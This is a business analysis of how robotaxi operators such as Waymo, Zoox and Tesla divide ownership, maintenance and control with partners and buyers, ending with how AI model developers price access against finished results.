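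A contract with a carmaker that was doing well in China, or that planned to sell the cars mainly in Europe, would be much stronger evidence for XPeng's model. Several quarters of income from cars sold, with no large development milestone in that period, would also be much stronger evidence.

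## 2018–2026: Waymo and other taxi operators divide the work with partners

Waymo keeps its AI driver for taxis, whereas Nuro and Wayve supply theirs to carmakers. But over the years Waymo has handed much of the other work to partners.

When Waymo opened its ride service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, it owned the cars, ran the app and set the fares. Fiat Chrysler built the minivans, and the car-rental company Avis cleaned and serviced them. Human drivers still sat behind the wheel, and Waymo didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

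### Who builds the cars

Many of Waymo's taxis are electric Jaguars. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, comes from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Zeekr delivers it without an AI driver, and Waymo installs its own sensors and computers in Arizona. In October 2024, Hyundai agreed to supply a third model, the electric Ioniq 5, from its factory in Georgia.

With two suppliers, Waymo can order more from one if the other raises its price. Hyundai's American factory also gives Waymo some protection against tariffs and other restrictions on Chinese cars.

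The companies announced these deals without giving prices or firm orders, and even large order numbers would have been a poor guide to eventual fleet size. In 2018, Waymo announced plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars. But its whole fleet came to 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Depots, bookings and fares

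Moove, a fleet management company founded in Nigeria, runs Waymo's depots in Phoenix and Miami. Under the deal described in Waymo's *Next stop* (2024), Moove looks after the cars, buildings and chargers, while Waymo keeps the app and the AI driver. Moove will expand this work to London next, according to Wamda's *Moove hits $2.1 billion valuation with $250 million Series C* (2026). Moove had about 150 people working on driverless cars in August 2026 and planned to have 500 by the end of the year.

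It isn't clear who owns the cars in Moove's depots. Moove offers to own fleets as well as manage them, and *Moove set to raise $1.2 billion debt round* (Akintaro, 2025) reported that it was close to borrowing $1.2 billion for a Waymo fleet. At $70,000 a car, that would buy about 17,000 cars, almost four times as many as Waymo had 16 months later, so Moove must have borrowed less or planned to spend the money over many years. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles in a federal investigation as company-owned, which suggests that Waymo still owns most of its fleet.

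Uber does more for Waymo than Moove does. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber agreed to clean and repair the cars and send them to passengers. Waymo operates the AI driver and provides roadside assistance and some passenger support. Passengers order an ordinary Uber ride and may get a Waymo, so they pay Uber's fare.

Waymo has also made a deal with Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, according to Value the Markets' *Waymo's robotaxi expansion will get a Lyft in Nashville next year*. Lyft agreed to look after the cars in Nashville, where passengers would order rides through Waymo's app at first and later through Lyft's as well.

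| Partner | Who owns the cars | Who maintains them | Who takes bookings and sets fares | What the companies haven't disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (Austin, Atlanta) | Apparently Waymo | Uber | Uber | How they divide fares and depot costs |
| Moove (Phoenix, Miami) | Unclear | Moove | Waymo | Moove's fee, and who bears the cars' loss of value |
| Lyft (Nashville) | Apparently Waymo | Lyft | Waymo at first | Lyft's fee and any share of fares |
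| Zeekr, Hyundai | Waymo or a fleet partner, after delivery | Waymo or a fleet partner | Waymo or a ride-hailing partner | Vehicle prices and minimum orders |
| Toyota | No joint fleet | No joint fleet | No joint service | Terms of any future deal |

One of Waymo's partners is partly owned by a competitor. In 2024, Uber led a $100 million investment in Moove, which runs Waymo's depots in Phoenix and Miami.

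### Waymo in private cars

In April 2025, Waymo and Toyota announced a preliminary agreement to explore working together, including on privately owned cars. The agreement did not commit Waymo to supply its AI driver or Toyota to buy it, and there was no public sign of a supply contract by late 2026. Darden also treats supplying carmakers as something Waymo might do later.

A private version would have to work without the depot staff who clean and inspect the taxis' sensors, and an owner might not clean the car for weeks.

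### Half a million rides a week

Waymo provided more than 100,000 rides a week in September 2024. The weekly total had passed 250,000 by May 2025, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025), and half a million by November 2026, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars therefore averages about 16 rides per car per day, compared with 23 for Pony.ai's newest cars in Guangzhou. The average for Waymo cars in service is somewhat higher, because the fleet includes cars used for testing.

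This growth is rapid but slower than Waymo had planned. Darden reports that Waymo expected to reach about a million rides a week in 2026.

Some of the delay is outside Waymo's control because, in California, it needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC, as Cruise did. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* notes that the DMV approved the Ojai and a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. The CPUC approved the related passenger safety plan almost nine months later (CPUC, 2026).

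Darden puts Waymo's annual revenue at more than $350 million. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's losses separately, but includes them with those of other businesses in its Other Bets division, which lost about $7.5 billion in 2025. That loss includes a one-off charge of $2.1 billion for Waymo employees' pay.

Alphabet led a $5.6 billion investment round in Waymo in 2024, and Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026. The second round alone was more than GM invested in Cruise's taxi business. If Waymo accounted for all of the division's 2025 loss, excluding the one-off charge, $16 billion would cover about three years of losses at that rate. Waymo can therefore afford to run its own service at a loss for longer than Cruise could, but that doesn't mean the service will become profitable.

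### What the crash record covers

Waymo has a much longer safety record than Cruise had. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

Waymo did this analysis itself. It counted the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever caused them, and compared them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties. It then adjusted the human crash rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo also assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes were missing from the records.

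Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Without the adjustment for missing reports, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, so the main finding doesn't depend on that assumption.

Waymo's comparison group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A city deciding whether robotaxis should replace taxis would also want a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo found no suitable public data. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day.

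*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal paper, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles using similar methods. Waymo also publishes the data behind its newer figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's cars and software make firm conclusions difficult.

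The record is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have been safer than the average driver on city streets. It is much less useful for freeways, because the human crash rate excludes them. A crash count also misses dangerous mistakes that hurt no one, and those mistakes got Waymo into trouble in 2026.

### A fault in every car

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and the danger of flooded roads, according to SFist (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

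The problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers, but nobody was hurt.

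California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering these rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have provided nearly three million rides during the period of the 11 incidents, or about 260,000 per incident. Most of those rides were on city streets, so the incident rate per freeway ride was higher. If a human taxi driver enters a closed lane, the company can retrain or dismiss that driver. But Waymo's cars share the same software, so a mistake by one car in California is a reason to worry about the cars in Phoenix and Miami as well.

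An operator can at least act on that worry quickly. Waymo took its cars off freeways without asking thousands of owners for permission or leaving them with a car that did less than they had paid for. It kept serving city streets, which limited the revenue it lost, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service in California after a 2023 collision.

Waymo still lost some of its most useful trips, including fast rides to airports. A 15-mile trip takes 18 minutes at 50 miles an hour but 45 minutes at 20, so a taxi limited to city streets can complete far fewer long trips in a day.

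Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, both of which appear to cover its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo hadn't found a permanent remedy by the end of the month, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Owners of ordinary cars, by contrast, often have to take them to a garage for a recall repair.

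Waymo had acted just as quickly earlier in the year, when its cars slowed down for floodwater but didn't always stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, it took Waymo a single day to limit where nearly 3,800 cars could drive.

But a quick update may not fix the problem. Waymo's changes after the May incidents didn't keep its cars out of construction zones. In November, NHTSA also began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had their red lights flashing. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update.

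Officials can also restrict a fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave an area during an emergency and stay out until it ends.

Waymo's decisions also affect its partners. Passengers in Austin order Waymos through Uber, but Waymo decides whether the cars can use the freeway. Uber can send human drivers instead, and it would depend less on Waymo if it had robotaxis from several developers.

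### How much Uber can demand

Suppose a passenger pays Uber $20 for a ride, and a human driver would receive $14 of it. Uber then won't pay a robotaxi company more than $14 for the same ride. If the ride costs the robotaxi company $10 to provide, the two companies have $4 to bargain over. If no other company has an AI driver in the city, an even split would give the robotaxi company $12 and Uber $8.

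If two developers have equally good AI drivers and more cars than they can fill, each will slightly undercut the other to win the ride, until Uber pays little more than $10 and keeps almost $10.

Uber loses this advantage if a developer can fill its cars without Uber's help. If Waymo can earn $15 from the same ride through its own app, after paying to attract the passenger, it won't accept Uber's $14. A second developer doesn't help Uber keep Waymo, because Uber is already offering as much as it can afford.

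Uber has been adding alternatives to Waymo. Besides the Lucid cars with Nuro's AI driver, it has ordered 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Rivian cars are due to enter service in 2028. Uber will have a much stronger position if these cars work well, but it is paying some of the cost of proving that they do.

For now, Waymo seems to need Uber less than Uber needs Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports that their small partnership in Phoenix ended in 2026 when the contract expired, and that Waymo took back just over a dozen cars. In July, Uber confirmed that Waymo would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day.

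The companies may still work together after that. Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* reports that the current cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028. When Waymo's app launches, Uber will also be free to offer other companies' robotaxis in both cities.

### When an operator wants its own app

An operator has the most to gain from Uber when it enters a new city with only a few cars of its own. Waymo started in Atlanta with several dozen cars, according to Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*, and Uber gave the service area as 65 square miles. With 50 cars, there would be one for every 1.3 square miles, even when none had a passenger. Riders using a Waymo-only app might face a long wait, while Uber could send a human driver.

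Passengers who ask Uber for a Waymo can still get a human driver. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the experience a "crapshoot", according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Waymo also has a commercial reason to prefer its own app, where it can set its own fares and build a list of customers who will come back without Uber.

Waymo has apparently decided it can manage without Uber even in new cities. From the Atlanta launch in June 2025 to July 2026, it announced no new cities with Uber and started service through its own app in six others. A well-known company with money to spend on attracting customers may be able to do this when a smaller developer can't.

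Uber can still help an established operator at busy times. Suppose a city needs 1,000 taxis for four hours a day and 400 for the other 20. An operator that bought all 1,000 would have 600 sitting idle for those 20 hours. It could instead buy closer to 400 and leave the extra demand at busy times to Uber's human drivers, who bring their own cars. Even then, the operator doesn't have to put its robotaxis on Uber, because passengers who can't get one will open Uber's app anyway.

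### Chinese companies abroad

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run many of their own taxis in China but usually work with local companies abroad. Baidu arranged to offer its taxis through Uber in part of Dubai, working with the city's transport authority. Pony.ai works with the taxi company ComfortDelGro in Singapore. WeRide's taxis are available on Uber in Abu Dhabi, where a local company, Tawasul, runs the fleet. WeRide has also entered Denmark with GreenMobility, a Danish car-sharing company, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

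These partners already have customers and relationships with regulators. Using their depots also reduces the developer's risk, because a developer that has to leave a country can use its AI driver elsewhere but might have to sell any depot it owns there at a loss.

In return, the developers give up some of their bargaining power. Uber has deals with all three Chinese companies, and few passengers outside China have those companies' apps. They therefore resemble the developers competing for Uber's business in the example much more than Waymo does. A local taxi company could also switch developers once it has learned to run a robotaxi fleet, unless its contract or vehicles tie it to one developer.

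### Zoox builds the whole taxi

Zoox set out to do almost everything itself. Its co-founder Jesse Levinson said in Stanford eCorner's *Innovation By Vertical Integration* (2017) that Zoox would design the vehicle, develop the AI driver, and own and run the fleet. It would still buy many parts, including sensors and computers, from other companies where it could.

Levinson compared this with the iPhone. Apple developed its hardware and software together instead of putting a new operating system on another company's phone. A company that designs the whole taxi can put the sensors where the AI driver needs them and add backup systems for when parts fail. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or driver's seat.

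Levinson also said that ordinary cars weren't built to drive 100,000 miles a year for four years. A $100,000 taxi that lasted 400,000 miles would cost 25 cents a mile, compared with 40 cents for one that lasted 250,000. If passengers paid for 60% of the miles, the longer life would save 25 cents per paid mile.

Those savings are worthwhile only if Zoox can spread the cost of designing and building the vehicle over enough taxis. Waymo can order the Ioniq 5 from Hyundai, which also sells it to ordinary motorists and so doesn't need taxi orders to keep its factory in use. Even GM, which had its own factories, abandoned Cruise's purpose-built taxi. Zoox's advantage is that Amazon, which bought it in 2020, can pay for years of losses.

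Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, initially with free rides. Although it had built both the taxi and the AI driver itself, it began to rely on Uber for some of its passengers when it listed its vehicles there in November 2026.

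## 2025–2026: Tesla runs taxis and then sells the Cybercab

Like Zoox, Tesla builds its own taxi and AI driver and runs the service itself, but Tesla also offers the taxi to private buyers. The sales contract shows how much of an AI driver a company can sell while keeping control of it.

### From safety monitors to driverless rides

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters the month before that NHTSA was already investigating FSD collisions in poor visibility and was asking how the robotaxis would perform in those conditions. On 1 July, NHTSA asked how many taxis Tesla was running. Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), so its answer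 isn't public.

By October 2025, Tesla's Austin taxis had driven more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had covered more than a million miles with a driver. According to VectorShift, Musk expected to remove the safety staff from large parts of Austin by the end of the year and to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas.

The expansion took longer. In mid-November 2026, Tesla listed eight cities with a robotaxi service: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Dallas and Fort Worth are in the same metropolitan area, so Tesla was in seven metropolitan areas, or eight if the Bay Area counts.

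The Cybercab joined the Austin service on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla sent out dozens of them that day. In October, Musk said the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold in about a month, which would mean several hundred cars if it started with a few dozen.

Tesla's taxis had driven almost two million miles without a human driver by the end of that September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). That was about eight times the total three months earlier, so they drove roughly 1.75 million of those miles in the third quarter. About 100 busy taxis, each driving 70,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in a quarter. Waymo, by comparison, had more than 4,000 vehicles.

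Two million miles is enough to show whether an AI driver is very bad. Over that distance, Tesla's taxis would have had seven or eight injury crashes at the rate of the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, or one or two at Waymo's own rate. But fatal crashes are so much rarer that two million miles without one would prove very little.

Tesla's driverless mileage was still growing by more than 10% a week in October, and an analyst asked management what would happen if it kept growing at about 15% a week. At that rate, weekly mileage would be more than 1,400 times as high after a year, but Tesla would run out of cars or passengers long before then.

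### More software customers, less profit

The taxis were still a tiny business compared with FSD. If passengers had paid $2 a mile for half of the two million driverless miles, Tesla would have taken in $2 million. Active FSD subscriptions, meanwhile, had doubled in a year and a half.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active FSD subscriptions, millions | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |

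The first figure comes from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and the last from 苏's account of the third-quarter results. Tesla (2026) reported 1.04 million for the third quarter of 2025 in its next quarterly report, which confirms that the latest figure is a 67% increase.

Tesla's count of FSD "subscriptions" probably includes people who bought the software outright. In the third quarter of 2025, the owners of about 12% of Tesla's fleet had paid for FSD. Tesla had delivered 8.5 million cars by then, and 12% of that is 1.02 million, almost exactly the number of subscriptions it reported.

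If all 1.74 million customers paid $99 a month, Tesla would receive about $517 million a quarter. If only the 700,000 added over the previous year did, it would receive about $208 million. Either amount is far more than the taxis could have earned, but well below the $2.76 billion Tesla spent on research and development that quarter.

That spending is the main reason for Tesla's lower profit. Operating income fell 56%, or about $900 million, to $718 million, while research and development cost $1.1 billion more than a year earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, links the fall to spending on AI and on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla also earned about $300 million less from selling emissions credits to other carmakers.

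The fall in profit is therefore weak evidence about whether Tesla should sell its AI driver or run taxis. Tesla named FSD subscriptions as one reason its gross margin on cars, excluding the credits, rose from 15.4% to 18.1%.

Tesla can also afford a sizeable fleet without its customers' money. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Even at the retail price, 100,000 Cybercabs would cost $3 billion. But Musk wants to build millions, and each million would cost $30 billion at that price.

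### A car without a brake pedal

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on the day the taxi entered service. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 Cybercabs, which is not a count of the taxis in service.

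One federal safety standard requires that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", but the Cybercab has no brake pedal. On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. In one of them, the agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls. If it had, removing them might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

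Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It answered by that deadline but marked the whole response confidential, so outsiders still don't know its legal argument. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, puts the amount at stake at $139 million.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption, as Cruise did for the Origin. But an exemption allows a company to make only 2,500 vehicles a year, less than 2% of the more than 125,000 Cybercabs that Tesla's Texas factory is equipped to build annually.

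Zoox's experience suggests that Tesla's approach is risky. Zoox certified its own taxi in 2022, and NHTSA questioned that decision too. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) reports that NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, which allowed Zoox to start charging passengers.

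Tesla may have better timing. NHTSA is working on eight changes to its rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and hopes to finish in the coming months. It says the existing standards remain in force until then. New rules would help Tesla with the cars it builds later, but they wouldn't necessarily settle whether it certified the first ones properly.

The inquiry also gives Tesla a reason to keep most Cybercabs in its own fleet for now. When a car doesn't meet a safety standard, American law requires the manufacturer to repair it, replace it or refund the owner. Tesla could park its own taxis while it looked for a solution, but it would owe every private buyer one of these remedies. Refunding 1,000 buyers would cost about $30 million, so Tesla can limit this risk by selling few cars at first.

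### What Cybercab buyers agree to

Private buyers pay $29,990 plus the compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the price includes the first month's subscription, that buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit, and that deliveries would begin in Austin in December.

Besides maintenance, the subscription covers the AI driver, an internet connection and roadside assistance. The car has no steering wheel, so an owner who stops paying can't drive it, whereas a Model Y owner who cancels FSD can still drive the car manually.

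The sales agreements that Muller obtained set a penalty of at least $50,000 for reselling the car without Tesla's permission, and Tesla can also disable the car remotely. The ban on unauthorised paid rides also covers deliveries. Owners generally can't lend the car to someone without riding along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.

The penalty for unauthorised resale is more than one and a half times the price of the car. An owner who paid $29,990 would have to sell it for almost $80,000 to break even, and the buyer might receive a car that Tesla had switched off.

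Tesla can also change the areas where the car drives. Radar Digital's *Tesla Cybercab costs US$ 29,990 and requires a monthly subscription* (2026) reports that Tesla can adjust the subscription too. These changes matter more to an owner than to a passenger. If Tesla stopped serving a neighbourhood, taxi passengers there could use another service, but a Cybercab owner who lived there would have a car that could not take them home.

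Owners also have to buy their own insurance, although they do none of the driving. Insurance usually gives drivers a reason to be careful, because a crash raises the premium. But a Cybercab owner can avoid crashes only by not using the car, while Tesla could reduce them by improving its software. Tesla still has a reason to do so, since its own taxis use the same AI driver.

### The cost of owning one

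Over five years, a buyer would pay $29,990 for the car and $17,641 for the 59 months of subscription after the free first month, about $47,600 in total. At 12,000 miles a year, this comes to 79 cents a mile, not counting tax, electricity, insurance or the car's resale value.

If electricity and insurance cost another $2,500 a year, the total would be almost exactly $1 a mile, so a buyer would save money if robotaxis charged $2 a mile but not if they charged $1. A human-driven used car would be far cheaper than either option, at 52 cents a mile including fuel and insurance, according to the San Francisco estimate.

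These figures favour the Cybercab because they assume all 12,000 miles are inside Tesla's service area. Many people drive that far only if trips to other towns are included. If an owner travelled 6,000 miles a year in the Cybercab, the car and subscription alone would cost $1.59 a mile, and the household might need a second car for its other trips.

If the owner could resell the car for $10,000 after driving it 12,000 miles a year for five years, the cost would fall by 17 cents a mile. But the owner could get that price only if Tesla approved the sale and the buyer expected Tesla to keep supporting the car.

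### Why Tesla restricts paid rides

A Cybercab can earn much more as a taxi than Tesla receives from the subscription. The table compares a privately used car with one that drives 50,000 miles a year and has a paying passenger for half of those miles. It assumes a fare of $1 a mile and uses the earlier estimate of 8 cents a mile for remote assistance, with one worker for every 30 cars.

| Per year | Private use | Taxi |
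|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Fares | None | $25,000 |
| Subscription fees | $3,588 | $3,588 |
| Subscription fee per mile driven | 30 cents | 7 cents |
| Cost of remote assistance | $960 | $4,000 |

The $25,000 in fares is seven times the subscription fee, but the cost of running the taxi has to come out of it. At 55 cents per mile driven, the $30,000 taxi from the earlier examples would cost $27,500 a year to run, so it would lose $2,500. At these fares, Tesla would have little reason to worry about competition from owners.

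At $1.50 a mile, the taxi would take in $37,500 a year and make a profit of $10,000, which Tesla would earn if it kept the car. If Tesla sold the car at the current terms and the owner ran it as a taxi, the owner would make about $10,400 a year. Tesla would collect $3,588 a year and spend $4,000 on remote assistance, so it would lose about $400 a year after the sale, even before paying for tyres and other maintenance.

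Tesla could solve this by charging owners a share of their fares. A fifth of $37,500 in fares would give Tesla $7,500 and leave the owner with about $2,900. The ban on unauthorised paid rides lets Tesla negotiate such a deal later. Without the ban, owners could keep the fares and still pay a fee set for household use.

The resale ban also protects Tesla's ability to charge fleets and households different prices. If households could resell their cars freely, a taxi company could buy from them and avoid whatever Tesla charges fleets. Companies that set prices this way often need to stop the customers who pay less from reselling.

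Some of these terms also make sense for safety and maintenance reasons. A set of tyres that lasts 40,000 miles would need replacing about every three years on a private Cybercab but more than once a year on a taxi, and Tesla would have to pay for every set under the subscription. Taxis also need frequent cleaning and inspection, which an owner might neglect.

The service-area clause is even easier to justify on safety grounds. Waymo had to take its cars off freeways several times in 2026, and Tesla needs to be able to do the same without asking each owner. The limit on lending may keep inexperienced passengers from riding alone in an unfamiliar car, but it also makes unofficial taxi services harder to run.

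Safety explains the resale ban less well, because a second owner would use the same software in the same places, and Tesla could make the sale conditional on an inspection. Profit could explain the ban, but so could a wish to stop buyers from reselling a scarce vehicle at a higher price. Tesla put a similar $50,000 penalty in its contracts for early Cybertrucks in 2023 for that reason, and nobody could have run those as robotaxis. If Tesla lifted the ban once Cybercabs were plentiful, it would be easier to believe that it was only worried about early speculation.

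### Selling to fleets

Dow reported that Tesla began looking for fleet buyers on the day of the Cybercab's launch, using a form that was also open to companies offering services such as depots. In October, *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (Moon, 2026) said that Tesla hoped to sell cars to other transport companies before 2027.

Fleet buyers could supply capital and local staff, as Pony.ai's partners do. But they would depend on a competitor, as the carmakers that turned down FSD would have. Tesla could, for example, give its own taxis access to an airport before theirs.

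Musk gave such buyers more reason to be cautious on the October earnings call, when he said Tesla would own and operate the great majority of Cybercabs itself. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said every Cybercab the Texas factory was then making went to Tesla's own fleet. He described the first customer deliveries as a small-scale way to learn how to support and manage cars that other people own.

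Owners of ordinary Teslas are still waiting for the robotaxi income Musk promised in 2019. To add their cars to the taxi fleet, they would also have to give up some control, by connecting the cars to Tesla's fleet-management system and keeping them within its service areas.

### A sale or a rental

The Cybercab contract is legally a sale, but the buyer gets few of an owner's usual rights. Like a typical renter, the buyer needs permission to lend the car or use it for business, can't sell it, and loses the use of it when the payments stop.

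The buyer still takes on an owner's risks. A customer who rented the car for $794 a month, which would cost the same over five years, could return it if the service area shrank or a better model came out. A Cybercab buyer has already paid $29,990 and bears the loss if the car becomes less useful. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the buyer supplies the capital while Tesla keeps most of the residual control.

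This gives Tesla considerable power over the monthly fee. If taxis charge $1 a mile, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would spend $12,000 a year on rides after giving up the car. Electricity and insurance for the car cost $2,500 a year, so the owner would save money by keeping it until the subscription reached about $790 a month, more than two and a half times the current fee. Tesla would be unlikely to charge that much while trying to attract new buyers, but unless the contract sets a limit, only competition and its reputation would stop it.

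Tesla has so far suggested that the fee will go down. Musk said $299 was too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Coase's theory would normally predict that customers will wait for the lower fee. But when a company cuts a subscription fee, existing customers usually pay less too, so someone who buys now pays the extra amount for only a few months. Cutting the price of the car would do more harm, because early buyers would get nothing back.

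The subscription therefore gives Tesla part of the advantage that Bulow found in renting, without tying up Tesla's own capital, because the customer still pays for the car upfront. But Tesla may have to charge less for the car because buyers know how little control they will have.

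## 2020–2026: AI model companies choose between selling access and selling finished work

Tesla needs a strict contract to keep control of the Cybercabs it sells. The developer of a general AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gets much of that control automatically because the model usually runs on computers the developer owns or rents. But the developer still has to decide how much of each customer's job to take on.

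In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) suggested that AI start-ups consider selling a complete service, such as translations instead of translation software, or taxi rides instead of self-driving cars.

Its advice was based on the costs it saw at AI companies. Ordinary online software companies kept 60–80% or more of their revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers, while AI companies often kept 50–60%. Many AI companies spent at least 25% of revenue on cloud computing and up to 10–15% on cleaning and labelling data. Those two costs would leave $60 to $65 of every $100 in sales, and some companies also had to pay people to step in when the AI failed.

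New customers were expensive too. Rare or unexpected requests could make up 40–50% of what an AI product was supposed to handle, and one company spent time collecting data and adjusting its model for each new customer. a16z based its margin figures for AI companies on several interviews with founders, so they are only a rough guide.

Some of this is now out of date. The firm urged start-ups to share one model among all their customers, which developers of general models do routinely. But every answer still uses computing power, and many customers still need help. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed $100 million, or $10,000 per engineer excluding salaries, to training 10,000 engineers who will build systems with customers.

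### Access, applications and payment for results

An AI developer can sell access to its model through an API, which lets a customer's software send work to the model and receive its answers. Customers usually pay by the token, a short piece of text. This resembles a licence, because the customer builds the model into its own product. The developer can also build an application, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and sell subscriptions to it. Or it can charge for a finished result, such as a settled complaint, much as a taxi company charges for a completed trip.

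Some developers give up more control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that customers can run it themselves. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes its Qwen models but also charges companies that would rather have Alibaba run them (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2026).

Most developers combine these approaches. Besanson (2026) estimates in *The Inference Bottleneck* that ChatGPT brought in about 66% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and its API.

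Charging for results changes who bears the risk that the AI fails. Suppose a retailer pays its staff $6 to settle each complaint. An AI system can try first, with staff handling any complaint it fails to settle. Each attempt costs 50 cents in computing. The developer can charge $1 for every attempt or $3 for every complaint the AI settles.

| Share of complaints the AI settles | Developer's profit per complaint, charging $1 per attempt | Developer's profit per complaint, charging $3 per result | Retailer's cost per complaint, paying per attempt | Retailer's cost per complaint, paying per result |
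|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.50 | $0.10 | $5.80 | $5.40 |
| 60% | $0.50 | $1.30 | $3.40 | $4.20 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $2.20 | $1.60 | $3.30 |

If the AI settles more than a third of complaints, the developer earns more by charging for each complaint settled than for each attempt. A retailer that expects it to settle fewer than a third would also rather pay for results, so the two can agree on this pricing even though they disagree about how well the AI works. As with a royalty, the developer shows its confidence by accepting payment only when the system works. A retailer that already trusts the AI would rather pay per attempt.

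Charging for results also lets the developer keep more of the savings when its AI becomes more efficient. If the AI can settle a complaint with half as many tokens, a customer that pays by the token pays half as much. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud company, on customers who reach OpenAI's models through its platform. They used almost twice as many tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%, so the average price per token must have fallen by around 40%.

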